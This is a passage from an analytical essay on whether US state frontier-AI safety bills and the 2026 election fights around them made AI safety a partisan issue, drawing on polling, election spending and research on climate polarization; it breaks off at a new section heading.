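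The White House opposed a Republican sponsor's frontier rules in Utah, a Republican state, so SB 53's Democratic origins can't fully explain its hostility. This weakens the claim that starting in Republican states would have kept the issue out of national politics. A 2026 campaign in Utah would have had a more sympathetic sponsor, but it would not have produced a law.

A critic could answer that 2026 was too late. By then the administration had spent months describing such laws as a blue-state project, and it may have seen HB 286 as a copy of California's law. In early 2024 there was no Republican president to send a memo. These points seem right, and they are the best remaining argument for starting in a Republican state. But the argument assumes that Utah would have passed a frontier bill two years earlier, when far fewer legislators anywhere had heard of the risk.

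It is also unclear how much of the bill's support in Utah came from concern about catastrophic risk. Fiefia said in the floor debate that a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life after its developer rushed the product out and ignored its own safety protocols. That is a good argument for making companies follow their safety plans, but a legislator moved by it might not care about catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens.

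### The 99–1 vote against the moratorium

People who think AI safety remains bipartisan often cite the US Senate's vote of July 1, 2025, when senators removed the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Before the vote, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked congressional leaders to drop it, and Republicans were among the 40 attorneys general who signed a letter opposing it.

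Republicans who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws were defying their party's leaders in Congress. Their opposition is weak evidence of their views on catastrophic risk, because most of them were defending something else. The governors objected to losing their states' authority. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who offered the amendment to remove the moratorium, was concerned about children's safety online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. An official can hold all of these views and still think that a law like SB 53 is a waste of time.

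The size of the majority is also misleading, because it includes senators who wanted to override state AI laws and expected to try again. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, had negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on those subjects. Blackburn abandoned the deal the day before the vote. Without it, the moratorium was going to lose, and senators who favored it had nothing to gain by voting for it on the record, so Cruz voted with the other 98.

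When the Senate voted, no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk in force. The laws that Republican governors and attorneys general were protecting in the summer of 2025 dealt with deepfakes, children, consumers and privacy. Utah's bill was a more direct test of whether Republican officials would defend a frontier safety measure against Washington, and Utah's majority leader put it on hold within days.

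## Did the public divide by party?

If the state campaigns hurt AI safety's standing with voters, Republican support for AI safety rules should have fallen since early 2024. Surveys slightly support the critics' prediction. Republicans have become less worried about AI and more willing to trust the federal government to regulate it, while Democrats have moved the other way. But the clearest of these changes followed Donald Trump's return to office, and a narrow majority of Republicans still say the government has done too little about AI.

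### Questions that Pew repeated

Changing a question's wording can shift answers about AI by tens of percentage points, so the best evidence comes from questions that a pollster has repeated in the same words. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has published results by party for at least three such questions. The figures on concern come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and Tech Brew (2025). The rest come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A negative gap means that Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

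| Pew question | When asked | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | June 2025 (5,023 adults) | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | February 2026 (5,119 adults) | 74% | 61% | +13 |
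| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | February 2026 (5,119 adults) | 65% | 53% | +12 |

On all three questions, Democrats became more worried relative to Republicans, by between 13 and 29 points.

The parties nearly tied on general concern in June 2025, which Tech Brew called "a rare consensus". Later polls for Fox News suggest that they may have been switching places, with Democrats becoming more concerned than Republicans. In December 2025, majorities of both parties wanted AI developed carefully, but Democrats were keener on this than Republicans (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A month later, Fox News found Democrats more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast.

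*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to June 2026, even though adults under 30 grew much more worried in that time. Age therefore explains some recent movement that has no obvious connection to party.

The nine-point drop in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025 is the best polling evidence the critics have. Pew recorded it before the White House began attacking SB 53, so those attacks can't have caused it. But Trump also won an election and canceled Biden's AI order in those two years. A Republican president who championed AI could have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats even if California had done nothing. Another weakness is that Pew asked about AI in daily life, which for most people means chatbots and job applications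 more than engineered pathogens.

### Trust changed sides with the presidency

In 2024, with Biden in office, Republicans had less confidence in government than Democrats did. By February 2026, the share with little or no confidence had fallen 9 points among Republicans and risen 20 points among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

Most of that reversal had probably happened within weeks of the inauguration. Anderson and Bishop also report a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, with slightly different wording, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

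People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, which explains the pattern well enough. The only big state fight up to then had ended six months earlier with the veto of SB 1047, and a failed California bill seems unlikely to have made Republicans trust Washington more.

The overall figures again show little sign of the parties trading places. Pew's total rose only from 62% to 67%, and Fox News described voters' lack of faith in federal AI regulation as largely unchanged since 2023.

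The answers about companies are harder to explain, because the same companies were building AI under both presidents. Democrats may have noticed technology executives moving toward Trump, and Republicans may have followed a president who praised the industry. The state fights may also have contributed, because a Republican who heard that California Democrats were targeting AI companies might have felt some sympathy for the companies. Even so, 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in them.

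The March 2025 survey also suggests why opponents liked to compare California's bills with European law. Only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Democrats. That 21-point gap makes the comparison a useful attack in a Republican primary or a congressional hearing, regardless of what the bill contains.

### Who wants more regulation

Democrats were already more supportive of regulation before any state took up catastrophic risk. In July 2023, before Wiener's outline and Biden's order, Pew Research Center (2023) asked 3,813 people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that government regulation of chatbots would go too far or not far enough. Two-thirds said not far enough. Governing reported that 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared it would go too far, a 14-point gap.

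In a 2024 Pew survey about AI in general, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much, a gap of 9 points (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*).

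The two polls asked different questions, so the apparent rapid polarization may not be real. Pew asked people in 2024 what they feared the government would do, while Annenberg asked in 2026 what it had done so far, which invited Democrats to judge the Trump administration. The Republican figures differ by only two points between the polls. If the gap did grow, it was because more Democrats wanted action, which advocates of AI rules would hardly count as a loss.

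Republican support might have risen too, perhaps to 60% or 65%, if something had not held it back. This is reasonable to suspect because AI became far more capable between the two surveys and the public mood worsened. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found views of AI souring in March 2026, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled toward it after two years of warming. Surveys can't rule out that something held Republicans back, but a Republican president who opposes most AI regulation is a more likely cause than state bills in California and New York.

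The parties differ much less when pollsters ask about specific safeguards. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for rules against catastrophic risks. In each party, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before release, the kind of rule SB 1047 was known for. A guaranteed off switch had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, and 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build systems until they can control them. The survey probably overstates support, because an advocacy group chose the proposals and the questions didn't mention their drawbacks. It is less clear why that would hide a gap between the parties.

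Some partisan disagreement appears when a poll question mentions a drawback of regulation. In April 2026 Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a clear difference between the parties, though more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

Regional differences look small as well. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing with arguments from both sides in the summer of 2025. Afterward, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work toward an international treaty on AI, as did 71% of people in very red states and 76% in very blue ones. However, someone in Alabama who welcomes a treaty might still resent a California law.

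Annenberg's survey shows that party differences on AI regulation reappear when questions name politicians. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested (on immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76), and 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same. AI was unusually unpolarized for an American political issue, so it could still become much more polarized.

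The most direct measure of party coding is whether people think one party is better at handling the issue. In the fall of 2026, few adults thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). By then all three state laws had been enacted, and Trump had spent most of a year trying to override such laws. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, a result that Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, also puts at the top. 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Since well over a third of American adults are Republicans or lean Republican, some of them must have disapproved too.

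### The rival polls on SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each had a poll in which California voters agreed with them.

AIPI polled voters first, in July. Its question, printed in the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The question included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that the law would hurt small and open-source developers most. Voters supported the bill by 59% to 20%.

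A month later the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters and got nearly the reverse, with 28% in favor and 46% against. The questionnaire in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows why. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars if they ignored "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave. The pollsters gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety tests, weapons, or that the bill covered only the largest models, which few small startups could afford to train. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted this poll just before the legislature's final votes, according to The American Prospect.

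AIPI's wording was fairer than that, but AIPI wanted the bill to pass. After critics complained, its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, one of the bill's critics. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on September 13 and 14, about two weeks before the veto. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the main question, which explained that the bill would require audits and create a new state board. The question also included the opponents' argument that harming open-source AI would concentrate power in a few companies and could set back safety research. Voters still supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

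| Poll of California voters, 2024 | Support–oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59–20 | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Bold Decision, August | 28–46 | No split published | No split published | |
| AIPI, on changes sought by Anthropic | 65–25 | 72% | 57% | 15 |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 62–25 | 68% | 53% | 15 |

Support was 34 points higher in the joint poll than in Bold Decision's. That difference is larger than the party gap in any of these polls, so an apparent shift in opinion between two differently worded surveys may reflect how the polls were conducted. The joint poll deserves the most weight because a knowledgeable opponent approved the case against the bill. It found 62% support, well below the figure near 80% that Wiener later cited.

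It also suggests that Republican voters in California had not dismissed the bill as a Democratic project, even after seven months of argument. A majority supported it after hearing both sides. Support among Republicans rose between July and September, but the question wording differed and each sample included perhaps a few hundred Republicans, so the rise isn't evidence of growing support.

Wording mattered just as much when polls asked whether a state should act at all. Bold Decision asked whether AI policy was best handled federally or by the states, and voters preferred the federal government by 51% to 25%. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive or leave AI to the federal government to avoid a confusing patchwork. Respondents favored California taking the lead by 47% to 34%. These results are compatible because people can prefer a national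 law and still want a state law when there isn't one. Annenberg's national survey in 2026 found 52% in favor of federal leadership. None of these answers amounts to a regional backlash against California, though polling Californians is a poor way to detect one.

Two other questions in the joint poll hint at the effect of party cues. Colson and Ball first presented arguments from each side and asked respondents which side they agreed with more. The supporters were chosen by 61% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans. Colson and Ball then repeated the question with names attached to each side. The supporters' list included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, the *Los Angeles Times* and a large union, and the opponents' list included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed. Democratic agreement with the supporters fell to 50%, while Republican agreement was nearly unchanged at 47%, so the party gap shrank from 15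 points to 3.

This is what one would expect if Democrats noticed Pelosi's name, and it fits the idea that the mixed cues of 2024 kept opinion from dividing by party. But it isn't a proper test, because everyone saw both questions and the arguments changed along with the names.

### What happened with climate change

The precedent of climate change should worry advocates most. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to explain why Republican voters had become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of public skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then used an automated method to track possible causes over the same years and compared the timing.

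Messages from Democratic leaders mattered a great deal. Republican skepticism rose after Democrats spoke up more for climate science. Big Think reports that changes in opinion did not predict changes in the leaders' messages. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read a statement of the scientific consensus with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the same conclusion for at least some participants.

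In the climate study, Democratic support was enough to put Republicans off. This finding helps critics of the state campaigns more than any poll about AI does. The campaigns' defenders say that Trump and David Sacks made the issue partisan by attacking state laws, but the finding implies that a politician like Wiener could reduce Republican support even if no Republican leader ever responded.

But voters have to hear a party's message before they can adopt it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, using differences over time and between countries, as well as an experiment. News consumption was perhaps the best predictor of whether conservatives doubted climate change, but it made no difference to their views on evolution, which politicians rarely argue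 about. Conservatives who ignored the news were therefore less likely to pick up their party's position on climate change.

Democratic messages about the climate came from national leaders over many years. A state senator wrote SB 1047, the fight over it lasted less than a year, and the most famous Democrat involved opposed it. The state campaigns were probably too small, and their party signals too mixed, to divide ordinary voters by party the way climate did. Two or three years is also a short time in which to look for such a divide.

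An experiment like the one on climate could isolate the effect for AI. Researchers would describe SB 53 to everyone in the same words, but tell a random half that it was a California law signed by Governor Newsom. If Republican support were ten points lower in that half, the label would be the cause. Swapping in Utah and Doug Fiefia would show how much a Republican sponsor helps.

National politicians are now a bigger risk than state ones. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a Washington conference on AI's dangers that September, where both men appeared. That is a much more mixed signal than Republicans ever got about the climate. But Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, were also about to introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Sanders becomes the politician most associated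 with the issue and Bannon becomes less prominent in it, the climate study predicts a Republican backlash that advocates could not fairly blame on California's state politicians.

### Voters who had never heard of the bills

Most Americans have heard of AI, but that doesn't mean they have heard of SB 1047. In Bold Decision's survey, 87% of likely California voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, and 78% of Annenberg's national sample had heard at least a moderate amount.

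Voters who had never heard of SB 1047 couldn't know that a Democrat wrote it, that unions backed it or that its sponsors had ties to effective altruism. The bill could shape their opinions only if someone better known passed on some version of it. A Republican in Ohio, for example, might hear Trump complain about a patchwork of state laws and hear nothing about catastrophic risk. Any effect on the general public would therefore have come mostly through national politicians, and polls can't separate it from the effect of everything else those politicians said about AI.

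People who follow politics closely are the most likely to have learned about the bills directly. Tesler's findings suggest that Republicans in this group would shift their views first, and those views could shift a lot without changing the Republican average much. These Republicans also matter out of proportion to their number because they include donors, activists and legislative staff.

California allows a crude comparison between Republican voters and legislators. In mid-September 2024, 53% of Republican voters supported SB 1047 after a pollster described it. Two weeks earlier, only 2 of the 11 Assembly Republicans who voted on the bill had supported it. The legislators knew far more about who was behind the bill, but they had also heard from lobbyists and may have disliked regulation more than their voters did. A poll comparing Republicans who follow political news with those who don't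 could give a clearer answer.

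## Did the "doomer" label and AI money hurt candidates?

Few voters had heard of the frontier AI bills, but in 2026 some could vote for or against the legislators who wrote them. Assemblymember Alex Bores, author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in November. There is little sign that the doomer label lost them votes, which it should have done if the critics are right about reputational damage. The main reason is that the opponents with the most money attacked Bores over something else. Bores also faced a newer charge, that he was an AI company's candidate.

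### A crowded primary in Manhattan

New York's 12th district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is so Democratic that the June 23 primary effectively chose its next member of Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, opposes state AI rules and wants a single national framework. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the network announced plans to target Bores in November 2025, before Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. The network later accepted the amended version of the law, according to Newsday (2026), but still targeted Bores.

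Public First, a rival network heavily backed by Anthropic, supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safety rules. It entered the race in February 2026 with $450,000 for Bores. By then Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future later claimed that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war, although its own side had spent first.

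Spending for Bores soon exceeded spending against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives final totals of more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, and about $15 million from Public First, which supported him. Other groups also helped Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. A report carried by WYSU (2026) put total spending by AI and tech groups on both sides at more than $29 million. If Leading the Future supplied nearly all of the money against Bores, roughly $21 million supported him.

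*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower count, based on federal election records. It found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million, still far more than Leading the Future spent. The $21.3 million was about 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries in 2026, so no other race offers a comparable test.

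Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won, and Bores finished second. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way", according to the Associated Press story that Newsday carried. So a voter who preferred Lasher was not rejecting AI safety rules.

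Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he was endorsed by the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and many of the district's Democratic clubs. Fortune (2026) reports that Bloomberg contributed $10 million and that Lasher was the favorite. Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's attacks total about $18 million, close to the high estimate of what AI and tech groups spent to help Bores. It's therefore misleading to say that AI money crushed Bores, or that he lost despite an overwhelming advantage.

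Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also found it telling that the network did not celebrate the result. He is probably partly right, since Bores did become nationally known as the industry's target. But Bores rose in the polls while Public First and its allies were spending heavily on him, and that spending must account for at least some of the rise.

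### What the attack ads were about

An early Leading the Future ad targeted Bores over his support for regulating AI, according to NOTUS. The network then funded an attack on his former employer, Palantir, a data company whose software US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses.

City & State (2026) reports that Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack ad in December and at least $326,000 on the next one, which accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from building and selling technology for ICE. In *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Wright quotes one script: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores called the claims false and defamatory and sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. He says he left Palantir because of its immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

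Leading the Future's choice to attack Bores over ICE is the best evidence from the race about the doomer label. The group had a strong motive to make AI safety look ridiculous, since it wanted other politicians to avoid the issue, and it had enough money to find out which attacks worked. It evidently thought that ICE would hurt Bores more than a warning about AI doomers in a district full of Democrats angry about deportations. Public support for the RAISE Act may help explain why. Janssen cites a June 2025 poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it.

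A Manhattan primary is weak evidence of what would work on Republicans, though. Calling a Republican legislator a doomer who copied California might do real damage in Texas, but the AI groups did not try that there either, at least not in the ads that reporters examined. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in the state, using groups with generic names and ads that did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted one of the candidates, Chris Gober, as a "Trump conservative", according to KION.

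### The candidate of an AI company

The second harm to Bores's reputation came from his own side's funding. Several rivals pointed out that a large AI company had helped fund the groups supporting him. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of President Kennedy, told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Leading the Future similarly accused Anthropic and its allies of using five "dark-money" super PACs to prop up his campaign.

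This charge is more awkward for advocates than "doomer" is. Someone who calls a candidate a doomer concedes that the candidate is sincere, but an advocate who wants to restrain AI companies and accepts help from one gives voters reason to ask what the company expects in return. The White House had already accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suited it, and in Manhattan, Democrats made a similar accusation against a fellow Democrat.

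Carson disputes that Public First is Anthropic's tool, saying it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed $20 million. Sledge adds that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it pay for elections, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. The condition matters less than it seems to, because paying for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns. Still, the records do not show that Anthropic chose Bores or that he owed the company anything, and he had written the RAISE Act before the network spent any money on him.

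Bores said the race was "one ideology versus another", and Larsen said he decided to help because OpenAI had threatened to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Both explanations are plausible. An advocate facing a $10 million threat can hardly refuse help, and the only donors who can match that sum quickly tend to be rich people with a stake in technology. But the help made it harder to tell a simple story about an underdog fighting the industry.

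No poll isolates the charge's effect, so it is hard to tell how many votes Bores lost because of it. His rivals used it repeatedly, which suggests they thought it worked. His second-place finish, even with so much support, doesn't show that the support backfired, because without it he would have faced more than $8 million of attacks with little to answer them.

State legislators elsewhere may have learned more from the race than Manhattan's voters did. Alyssa Cass, who worked with the Bores campaign, said Leading the Future wanted members of Congress to believe that regulating AI would end in "complete political destruction". Fortune reports that Public First sent the opposite message, that politicians who lead on AI rules can expect help. After this primary, a cautious legislator might conclude that writing a frontier AI bill attracts both powerful opponents and powerful allies, and that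 support from those allies also creates problems.

### Wiener and Fiefia

Wiener had an easier race for California's 11th district. He defeated San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan for the seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Pelosi had also been the best-known Democratic critic of SB 1047, but she may have had other reasons for endorsing Chan.

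Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found that at least $18 million was spent in support of Wiener and $5 million in support of Chan. They attribute Chan's disadvantage to Wiener's experience, money and head start, an explanation that would fit many races in which AI never came up. Wiener had represented San Francisco in Sacramento for years and was famous for his work on housing long before he wrote an AI bill.

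Wiener's victory rules out a strong version of the reputational argument, in which being the public face of SB 1047 ruins a politician. He could still have lost a few points to the "doomer" label, and San Francisco is home to many of the people who most admire him for SB 1047 as well as many who hate it. Both candidates were Democrats, so the result also can't show how the label affects a contest between the parties.

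Bores lost and Wiener won, but in both races the better-established candidate won, and neither winner made a cause of opposing state AI safety rules. Someone who looked at the candidates' endorsements, experience and money, but not their AI records, would probably have predicted both results. The main exception is Pelosi's support for Chan, Wiener's opponent.

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House had stopped in February, won his race for the state Senate in the same week that Bores lost. Axios reports that he made an issue of AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money and promised to keep working on AI policy. The administration's opposition to his bill did not end his career, even in a state where Republican voters decide most elections. As with Wiener, though, one victory can't show whether he would have won by more had he not introduced the bill.

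By July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported no clear pattern of candidates winning or losing on AI alone. Leading the Future had softened its language. Its spokesman told Janssen that any claim that it opposed regulation was "flat wrong", and after the primary its co-founder Josh Vlasto promised to support candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The group would not have needed to talk this way if it thought voters despised AI safety.

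### The November results

The AI networks did much worse in the general election, but it is hard to learn anything about AI safety from the results. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and gained in states where they rarely win. Both networks had Republican and Democratic arms, and most of the Republicans either one supported in competitive races lost.

The table lists the competitive races for which *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports both a winner and spending by AI groups. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

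| Race | AI group and spending | Candidate it favored | Result for that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million or more | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against the incumbent | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
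| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson, Republican | Lost |
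| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall, Republican | Lost |

Democrats ran in eight of these nine races and won all eight. In the ninth, in Nebraska, Ricketts beat an independent. Public First won in Colorado, where it sided with the Democrat, and lost in Alabama, where it supported the Republican, though its position on AI was the same in both states. Leading the Future supported Republicans in both of its races and lost both. Party accounts for every result, so the candidates' and donors' views on AI aren't needed to explain any of them.

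A wave like this can hide real harm from the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being called a doomer loses a candidate 2 points and that the national mood gives every Democrat 6. The label would look harmless when a Democrat who was called a doomer still gained 4 points and won, but very damaging when a Republican with the same label lost. A useful test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar districts, and it would need many more races than these.

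Stan reports that Public First nevertheless called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The claim is partly fair. Leading the Future began with about $100 million, made Graham its biggest bet in a competitive general election, and lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But voters who rejected Graham were not necessarily choosing Public First's position, and they also rejected one of Public First's Republicans.

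The primaries are slightly more informative about Republicans, because the national wave could not help a Democrat there. Marques and Ricketts both won their nominations with Public First's support, so a link to Anthropic's side of the fight does not automatically make a candidate lose among Republican voters. This evidence is weak, because Ricketts was an incumbent senator and few primary voters would have known who was behind the ads.

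Overall win rates are even less useful because super PACs often back candidates who are certain to win, which earns goodwill and makes the group look powerful. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money in safe seats, according to Stan. The AI networks had mostly stopped trying to decide close elections before November. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

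### Anger at data centers

The label that did appear in competitive races targeted candidates friendly to the industry. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown's ads in Ohio called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and that Brown won by about five points. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also campaigned against data centers.

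In NBC News's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took results like this to mean that data centers were a top issue for most voters, but such results may not show that AI decided the election.

Lundry, who tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centers, disagrees. In the same NBC poll, about 90% of voters said government corruption and the cost of living were major or crucial factors, and the war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above AI. Only about a quarter of voters in the Associated Press's poll called AI data centers crucial. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot.ai, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote.

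That survey also tested question wording. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, the share answering "a lot" or "some" was 33%. OpenAI paid for the survey and might like this result, but the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss. NBC's 56% probably includes many people who would have voted the same way if no one had mentioned AI.

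Anger at data centers, whatever its effect on votes, is different from concern about catastrophe. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI, about the same share as chose strain on the power grid. "Harm from AI" could mean lost jobs or chatbots that mislead children. A homeowner who votes against a nearby data center may never have thought about engineered pathogens, and people who do worry about them may not care where data centers are built. NBC's question combined AI with data centers, so its results can't separate these groups.

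Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having one built in their community, and Lundry gives the figures as 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats. Yet most Republicans voted for Republican candidates. The 25-point party gap is about the same size as the one Annenberg found in early 2026 on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and few people would say SB 1047 caused hostility to a local construction project.

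Advocates risk mistaking this anger for support. A new member of Congress who won by attacking data centers has a reason to vote for rules on electricity prices and construction permits, but may have no view on whether a developer should test its models for dangerous capabilities.

### How people respond to warnings of extinction

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message in a way that elections can't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

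The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants more throughout. This is evidence against one complaint about SB 1047, that talk of extinction would distract the public from immediate harms. The rise in concern also suggests that most people don't find the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd, since if they did, the headlines should have had no effect on their concern about it.

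Participants in the experiments read headlines containing warnings, but not the hostile replies that usually follow in politics, such as claims that the person giving the warning belongs to a cult or works for Anthropic. Greater concern also doesn't translate directly into votes. Researchers could measure the "doomer" label's effect far better by showing a random half of voters an ad that calls a candidate a doomer than by looking at Bores's defeat or Wiener's victory.

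The ranking of worries is still useful to candidates, because a politician who talks only about extinction leaves out the harms voters care about most. But the experiments give little reason to fear that mentioning extinction will turn voters away. Bores and Fiefia both combined catastrophic risk with other harms. Bores wanted rules on chatbots and data centers as well as frontier models, and Fiefia's bill covered children as well as catastrophic risk.

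### When company heads gave the warning

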